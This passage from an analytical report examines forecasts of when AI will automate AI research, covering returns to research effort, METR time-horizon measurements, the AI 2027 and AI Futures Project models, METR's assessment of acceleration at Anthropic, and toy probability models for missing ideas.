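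Training the largest models can take three months or more, which limits how often AI systems doing research can replace themselves with better ones. Developers can partly get around this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the system more capable. In its second report, Forethought tested a version of its model that accounts for the gains used to shorten training, and the main result hardly changed. However, that version assumes that developers can keep shortening the runs, which nobody has tested at the speeds involved.

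These limits point to a weakness in the equation. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but some discoveries have to come one after another. Economists developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, so it is a more reasonable guide to the years before human-level AI than to a period in which the research workforce grows a thousandfold.

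### Whether good ideas are running out

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that expectations of an intelligence explosion ignore how research usually gets harder as it goes on. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are warier and live further down. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

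His closest comparison to AI is computer hardware. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The industry maintained the pace only by greatly increasing its research effort.

The estimates of β support Thorstad's basic claim that ideas become harder to find. β is above zero in chess, vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. But an explosion requires only that ideas become harder to find more slowly than the AI workforce grows, and Thorstad's hardware example meets that condition. Over 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so r was roughly 5. Forethought gives similar values for hardware, about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing in general, though it says they may be too high.

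The economy as a whole looks much more like Thorstad's pond. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 for American productivity between 1948 and 2014. This estimate is uncertain despite the 66 years of data, because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step. The series is only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. The data did not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

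So falling research productivity does not by itself show that AI progress will fizzle out, and fields differ too much for a general rule to settle whether it will. Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long rapid growth can last. He points out that world population grew ever faster for much of the twentieth century, and that a famous 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. In Forethought's model, software progress also slows, because r falls as each improvement leaves less room for further ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, and say that nobody knows when AI research will reach its limits.

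The value of β matters for how hard human-level AI software will be to build, even if there is never an explosion. A field where ideas become harder to find can still reach its goal, but it needs a growing research effort, as the chip industry did.

### Abilities that no system has yet

All these estimates of r for software measure how efficiently programs do tasks that earlier programs could already do. Researchers can say that a new image-recognition system needs half as much computing as an old one because both can recognise the images. They cannot make that comparison for a task that no earlier system could do with any amount of computing.

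If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model. To include this in r, Forethought asked how many extra copies of the old system would be as useful as the improved one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that each doubling of training efficiency was as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Forethought chose 2, so the first adjustment in its chain doubles r.

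That conversion works only if a larger number of weaker systems can match a better one. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Similarly, a very large group of mediocre researchers might never make a discovery that one exceptional researcher could. If so, counting copies undervalues improvements in ability. But ability may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case an r based on ability would be lower than the published estimates.

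Genewein and colleagues describe two ways that new abilities might depend on effective compute. Abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, so steady exponential growth in effective compute would produce exponential growth in abilities. Or each new ability might need several times as much effective compute as the last, so the same growth would add abilities at only a constant rate. They think a definitive answer is impossible, and allow for anything in between.

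The measurements would be even less useful if the remaining tasks required a discovery that nobody has made yet. Researchers could make today's methods a thousand times as efficient, with an r of 2 throughout, and still not make that discovery. Estimating r beforehand would not show whether it would take one person a year or a whole field several decades.

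## Forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasts use the length of tasks AI systems can complete to predict when those systems will manage the tasks that make up AI research. Unlike measurements of efficiency, this approach can account for new abilities. Most such forecasts start from measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

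### How METR measures a time horizon

A single test is a poor guide to long-term progress because AI models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and researchers then replace it with a harder test whose scores are not comparable. METR instead rated every task by how long it takes a person. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, this put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as a 2025 model that could write complex programs.

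The measurement has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks with clear goals, mostly in software. Its original set combined 66 tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, a group of longer tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. An AI model attempts each task several times, with tools for running code.
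4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log<sub>2</sub>(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b describes how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50 percent.

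The table gives METR's results for four models from late 2025 and early 2026. Developers have since released much stronger ones.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high) | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

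The gap between the two columns is larger than it would be if tasks were hard only because they were long. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model evidently fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. Extending its fitted curve to a 99 percent success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That extrapolates too far to take literally, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a five-hour horizon can replace someone for five hours.

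METR also has few tasks long enough to test the best models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR has since warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

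The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons, which METR had earlier put at seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the newer data show horizons growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The same article forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising at the same pace once it is large.

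### What ten more doublings would take

Ten doublings from a 12-hour horizon would bring it to about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. How long that takes depends on whether each doubling is easier or harder than the one before, which is the easy-or-hard question again in the form of a single parameter. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes q times as long as the last, n doublings take

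d × (1 − q<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − q) months

or simply d × n months if q is 1. The table starts with a doubling time of four months.

| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time than the last | 26 months | 35 months | 38 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |
| 10 percent more time than the last | 64 months | 229 months | 658 months |

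It is hard to tell from past data which row is right, because the rows start out so close together. Three doublings take 10.8, 12 or 13.2 months. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the central estimate, an uncertainty of more than two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling.

Successive doublings can get harder even when the doubling time is steady. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months while research input triples every year. Each doubling then takes about 44 percent more research input than the one before. A forecaster who expects research input to grow more slowly should expect the doublings to slow too.

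### The AI 2027 forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he became known for a 2021 forecast that described the next four years reasonably well. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, with a separate forecast of when this might begin.

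The forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the work of a leading company's best software engineers faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. Its inputs were the current horizon, the time it took to double, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how much AI was already speeding up research. The forecasters gave some probability to the doubling time staying constant, some to it lengthening, and a large share to it shrinking by 10 percent with each doubling.

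The second method started from the date when AI systems would reach top scores on RE-Bench. The forecasters then estimated how long it would take to close each gap between that test and real engineering, such as the need to work in large codebases or without clear feedback. With typical settings, the model's median dates for a superhuman coder were in 2027 and 2028.

The group estimated how long people without AI help would take to get from a superhuman coder to fully automated research, then adjusted for how much the coders would speed up the work. A commenter on Interconnects who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible puts the unaided time at perhaps five years. If superhuman coders made research five times as fast, the work would take one year.

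### titotal's objections and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal examined the forecast's equations and code, and mainly criticised its accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the other inputs hardly matter. Even a thousandfold error in today's horizon would barely change the forecast. As the table above shows, a system that needs 30 doublings arrives only a year after one that needs 10, even though its target task is a million times longer.

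titotal also argued that nothing in the data singled out this curve, since others fitted the few points available about equally well and gave very different dates. Another objection concerned the speed-up from AI assistance. Running the model backwards gave a history of research progress that did not match what its makers believed about the past. And a graph that the group had circulated did not come from the model itself.

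Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, and his colleagues accepted some of this criticism. They corrected how the model filled in the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder, and Lifland later apologised for publishing a simplified curve. But they continued to defend accelerating growth. They argued that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and that the curve must shoot upwards at some point because such systems would have no finite horizon.

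The argument is sound if the horizon is defined that way and if such systems will exist. But it does not establish when the upward bend starts or how sharp it is, and a forecast needs both. The curve could stay exponential for another decade before bending. On this point titotal's criticism still stands, because the 10 percent was a judgement about how quickly software gets easier to improve, and the dates depended heavily on it.

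### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast with a larger model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the route into three stages:

- In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff.
- In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
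- In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

The model now treats the horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need and when developers will have it. The forecast date therefore depends on the growth of computing power and labour, both of which could slow down, and on how much AI speeds up the research. Users can choose whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, equally hard or harder.

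Once coding is automated, more coding ability helps less and less, because experiments still need computing power. Further acceleration comes mainly from research taste. Each doubling of ability takes less time than the last if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. This condition is similar to r being above 1.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's horizons and past increases in computing power are based on data. The horizon that an automated coder needs is a guess, and the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next is largely a guess too, because the available data fit several curves. The project also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

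The new model put the median date for a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research rather than from new evidence, which suggests that these dates depend heavily on the structure of the model. Lifland also allowed for mistakes and data shortages, which moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, with an 80 percent interval from 2027 to 2085.

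Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The shorter horizon alone takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, or about six months less at four months per doubling. His median forecast for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

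By August the group had lost some confidence in the horizon itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the group's method. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about whether doublings would get easier. The group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Specifically, they extrapolated the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast has a gain of 0.5, and three doublings raise it to 4, which makes the engineer five times as fast.

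Their other new measure, revenue, also has a weakness, because the combined growth of several companies can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a large company grows 3.5-fold every year and one a tenth its size grows tenfold every year, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.4-fold over three years.

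### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Better evidence on acceleration would have to come from inside an AI company. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks between August and October. They saw test scores for released and unreleased models, training budgets, staffing data and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

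METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect the result, since Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 that left out the newest of them.

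The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

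METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

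Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

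METR's access let it test Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

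Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. These answers came from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

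Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, research would not progress twelve times as fast, because the tasks that AI does not speed up would limit its pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, has used similar reasoning to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output, though some colleagues dispute his assumptions. For example, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and their code output more than doubles, either their other work has sped up too or they are writing more code for each project.

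### How the assessment changed the forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80 percent of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

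All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all mental tasks before 2028, a stricter standard than HLMI. The table lists the dates from their separate methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
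| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on evidence from one company, which makes the agreement between their dates less reassuring. The dates also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, as the original horizon forecast did. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision (1 percent in March, 26 percent in August) reaches 100 percent in November 2027. If instead the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) kept growing by the same factor each month, the share would pass 95 percent by February 2027. The last few tasks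 could also prove much harder than the rest, in which case neither curve would be right.

The February date comes from running the model many times and discarding every run that does not match METR's estimate. This is legitimate if the model's structure is right. But when a model gives an observation less than a 4 percent chance, its structure may be wrong, and any error in the structure also affects the runs that are kept. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not settle on an explanation. Adding their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later. A true speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would presumably move it later still.

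The group's view of its own scenario had also changed abruptly. In an earlier scoring of *AI 2027*, discussed by Second Thoughts, the speed-up from AI was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted for that date, but in November the group estimated that it was five months ahead. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought many people were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

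### Easier steps or more research

If progress has doubled in speed, the software steps may have become easier, or developers may be putting more research into each one. Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives labour a weight of one-third and computing two-thirds, allows a rough calculation. If AI made researchers 12 times as productive and computing for experiments did not change, effective research would rise by a factor of 12<sup>1/3</sup>, or 2.3. Progress should then be 2.3 times as fast if the steps were no harder than before. If it were only 1.7 times as fast, each step must have come to need about a third more research. But if productivity had in fact only tripled, effective research would have risen by a factor of 1.4, and the steps must have become somewhat easier for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

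So the answer depends on the productivity gain, and the public evidence for that is a set of informal polls. If METR's guess of 80 percent is roughly right, more research input is the better explanation for most of the recent acceleration. METR's staff had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration difficult without a remarkable increase in other inputs, which AI labour could provide.

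Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, had accelerated, apparently because a new method, training models to reason step by step, made further gains easier for a time. The acceleration is some evidence that the steps to human-level AI software are easy, but a forecaster who extends the faster trend assumes that the method will keep producing gains or that another will replace it.

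### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a reliable way to score the result. Developers also need both to train models by reinforcement learning, so abilities should grow fastest on the kind of task that METR can measure most easily.

The choice of tasks can move a forecast by more than a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon on especially easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's set. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's set. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at four months per doubling.

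Much of the work that HLMI must do is hard to check. A travel agent's client may not know what she wants until she has seen a few itineraries, and nobody knows whether the holiday was a success until it is over. Research has the same problem, because it can take a year to find out whether a chosen direction was right. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to model training. Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

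METR says the estimate of acceleration could be too high, because its index concentrates on checkable tasks and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the estimate could be too low, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects, and because AI might first automate much of AI research and then help develop methods for the work that is harder to score.

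Whether that would succeed depends on why the remaining work is difficult. If models only need more practice at it, better training tasks may be enough, and the horizon trend is a reasonable guide. If the work requires an idea that no one has had yet, horizons on METR's tasks could keep doubling without researchers getting any closer to finding it.

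## Building a fuller model of software difficulty

MTAIR's easy-or-hard assumption replaces several quantities with one judgement about small improvements. A fuller model would estimate four of them separately: the distance to human level, the research each step takes, the chance that an essential idea is missing, and the amount of research people and AI systems do each year.

### The parts of the model

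The first part covers gradual progress. Suppose human-level AI is n steps away, and the steps take c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on in researcher-years. Gradual progress is complete after T years, when

research done in years 1 to T ≥ c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>

As an invented example, suppose human level is five doublings of efficiency away and the first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years. If r, the returns to research effort, is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last, so five take about 11,200 researcher-years. A field that does 3,000 researcher-years of work in the first year, and 25 percent more each year after that, will finish in about three years. If human level is ten doublings away instead, the total is about 75,000 researcher-years and the same field will take almost nine years.

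The second part covers missing ideas. Let p be the chance that gradual progress is enough by itself, and d the yearly chance that someone finds the missing idea if it isn't. If the search begins only when gradual progress is complete, the chance of having human-level software by year t is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)<sup>t − T</sup>

The chance is zero before year T. After that, failure is possible only if the idea is needed and has not been found, so the chance of success is 1 minus the probability of that.

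### A toy case

The numbers in this example are invented. There is a 60 percent chance that gradual progress is enough and takes three years. There is a 40 percent chance that one missing idea is also needed, and that idea has a 10 percent chance of being discovered in each year after those three.

By the end of year ten, researchers have had seven years to look for the idea. The chance that they still haven't found it is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48 percent. The overall chance of failure is therefore 0.4 × 0.48, or 19 percent, and the chance of success is 81 percent.

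The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the toy case | Other values | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that gradual progress suffices | 60 percent | 40 or 80 percent | 71 or 90 percent |
| Time that gradual progress takes | 3 years | 1, 6 or 9 years | 85, 74 or 64 percent |
| Yearly chance of discovery | 10 percent | 5 or 20 percent | 72 or 92 percent |
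| Start of the search | After year 3 | Immediately | 86 percent |

The cost of each step has surprisingly little effect on the chance of success. Halving the cost of all five doublings shortens gradual progress from three years to less than two, but raises the chance of success only from 81 to about 83 percent. The gradual steps are also equally easy whether or not an idea is missing, so MTAIR's difficulty node cannot represent the 40 percent.

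A single date is a poor summary of this forecast. The median is three years, but the average wait is seven, and the chance of success doesn't pass 95 percent until year 23. If year three ends without success, the forecaster learns that an idea is missing, and the chance of success in the next seven years is only 52 percent.

Replacing the fixed inputs with distributions can change the answer considerably. If gradual progress is equally likely to take three years or twelve, the chance of success within ten years falls to 40 percent, because nothing can succeed in time in the twelve-year case. If instead the yearly chance of discovery is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, its average is still 10 percent, but the chance of success within ten years falls from 81 to 77 percent. Seven years of fruitless searching would then lower the expected chance of discovery in the following year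 to about 4.5 percent, because the failures would suggest that the idea is hard to find. The waiting-time formula similarly lowers the expected chance after a long record of failure.

### When AI does more of the research

The toy case assumes a constant yearly chance of discovery, which is doubtful if AI systems take over more of the research. One way to account for this is to assume that a given amount of research always has the same chance of finding the idea. If the amount of research grows 20 percent a year from the start of the search, the ten-year chance of success rises to 90 percent. If it doubles every two years, the chance is 97 percent.

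That calculation holds only if AI systems are as useful for finding the missing idea as for ordinary improvements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an opposing view that today's systems may be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. If so, AI labour would shorten the first three years but not the search for the missing idea. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, which is evidence against a general inability to find new ideas. However, a proof is much easier to check than a proposal for a new kind of AI. A fuller model should have separate inputs for ordinary improvements and for the search for new ideas.

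### Inputs from data and inputs from judgement

| Input | What data can supply | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The efficiency, test scores and time horizons of today's systems | Which level counts as human |
| Cost per step | Past improvements and the research behind them | Whether the pattern will continue |
| Missing ideas | How often important ideas have arrived | Whether today's methods lack one, and how soon someone would find it |
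| Research input | Staff, spending, computing and the share of work AI does | Future growth, and how well AI replaces researchers |

Public data are sparse even for the inputs that can be measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a time horizon, which are both needed to calculate how much extra compute lengthens the horizon. All 35 open-weight systems (those whose trained parameters the developer has released) had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon from METR. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a compute estimate. The gaps reflect what companies choose to publish, so the seven systems with both figures are not a random sample.

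Revising a test can also distort the measured trend. Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions of METR's time horizon measure and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who joined the two series without a correction would see progress speed up at the switch even if the actual rate had not changed. Reliably detecting a 10 percent mismatch would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

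The most useful new data would come from inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends finding out how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. Suppose a company doubles its research budget and its models improve no faster than before. Explaining this requires the breakdown as well as the total. If the extra money paid for AI labour that mostly waits for experiments, the obstacle is a shortage of computing for experiments. If the company increased all three kinds of spending equally, ideas have probably become harder to find.

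Better figures for AI's share of the work would also help, since the available ones differ widely. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, but in August they completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision. Even if AI worked instantly, a share of 80 percent would limit the speed-up of research to fivefold, and a share of 26 percent would limit it to 1.35-fold. Writing code is only one part of research, so the figure for code is a poor measure of AI's overall share.

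### The Uncertain Future

The idea of asking for these judgements separately is older than MTAIR. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website where people could build their own forecasts of human-level AI. Users drew a probability distribution for each of several questions, such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computing it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war or other disaster would interrupt the work. The site displayed experts' opinions beside each question, so someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt an expert's view.

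Even experts put too much confidence in a scenario they can easily picture, and the designers wanted to counter this known bias. Many users found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they considered most likely, which happens easily when a scenario has several uncertain parts.

The site combined the answers using the mathematics of continuous-time Bayes nets. In these networks, a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of other variables. In the toy case, the rate of discovering the missing idea could rise when AI systems begin to do most of the research.

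Rayhawk and colleagues also proposed a broader framework that includes stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that follow a trend but receive random shocks. A simple version for software efficiency, S, would be

d(ln S) = g dt + σ dW

Here g is the growth rate, which can depend on the amount of research and on how advanced the software already is. The second term adds random shocks, and σ sets their size. An equation like this suits efficiency or spending, which change continuously, while a Bayes net suits a discovery that happens once. A fuller model of software difficulty needs to represent both kinds of change.

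The website was an early trial with a fixed structure. Users could enter their own numbers but could not add a cause that its designers had left out.

### Feedback in MTAIR's network

MTAIR's network is acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. If AI ability influences the amount of research in the model, research can't also influence AI ability. The team acknowledged that the model therefore handled feedback poorly. Their examples included early AI systems that raise economic growth, and hardware spending that lowers hardware costs.

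The model did allow algorithmic progress to be faster if AI helped with research before HLMI arrived. But it left out the feedback in which faster progress produces better AI assistants, which then speed up progress further. For example, a single 20 percent speed-up would fit twelve years of progress at the original pace into ten years, while research that got 20 percent faster every year would fit in about 26.

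The standard way to model feedback loops is to give each variable a separate node for each year. AI ability in 2027 then affects research in 2027, which affects AI ability in 2028, and no arrow points backwards. Twenty variables over thirty years would need 600 nodes, but the same few equations could connect each year to the next.

Some feedback would remain hard to include. Forecasts attract money and researchers, as Moore's law did when chip companies began to treat it as a target, so a modeller would have to estimate how people will react to a forecast before making it.

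### Asking experts

Where data is lacking, the model's inputs have to come from judgement, which has a poor record in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

The MTAIR team planned to choose different experts for different questions, since an evolutionary biologist may know nothing useful about training methods. They also considered pairing specialists with generalist forecasters, who know less about AI but may be better at assigning probabilities. Under the plan in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, an expert could make one estimate depend on another, for example by giving one rate of hardware progress if AI boosts the economy and another if it doesn't. The plan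 would also add "meta-uncertainties", such as how reliable long-term forecasts are and whether the model has the right structure. These would reduce confidence in every result.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a more developed procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for each input, and the same group works through the whole model. This helps when the answer to one question depends on the answer to another, but a mistake the group shares can affect every input, much like an error in MTAIR's difficulty node.

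When asking experts about a missing idea, it would help to ask what the idea has to achieve before asking for a probability. An expert who thinks that today's systems lack causal reasoning can name tasks that such systems should fail at any size. Developers' later results on those tasks would be evidence about the 40 percent in the toy case.

Carefully chosen questions seem to be more informative. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes conditional trees, in which experts pick a few intermediate events and say how each would change their final forecast. In one study, questions experts produced this way were nine times as informative as ordinary questions on forecasting websites.

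### Building the network automatically

The MTAIR network was built by hand. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system in which a language model does much of this work. The language model extracts the claims in a text, arranges them by cause and effect, and then adds probabilities, producing a Bayesian network, the same general kind of model as MTAIR's. Meyer reports that the system cut the time needed to model arguments such as Carlsmith's from weeks to minutes, though the extraction was imperfect and the testing preliminary.

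If networks took little effort to build, people could build one for each side of a dispute and see where they differ. But a network extracted from an essay contains the essay's guesses, so its forecasts are no better than those guesses. Someone also has to check the numbers. For example, *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument that multiply to 6.4 percent, but gives a total of about 5 percent.

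Models with feedback may be harder to automate. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested language models on system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that affect one another in loops. In one test about the American Revolution, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced three feedback loops when the instructions required at least eight. Current systems are much stronger and would probably follow such instructions better, but they could still produce the required number of loops and get the loops themselves wrong.

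### Testing the model

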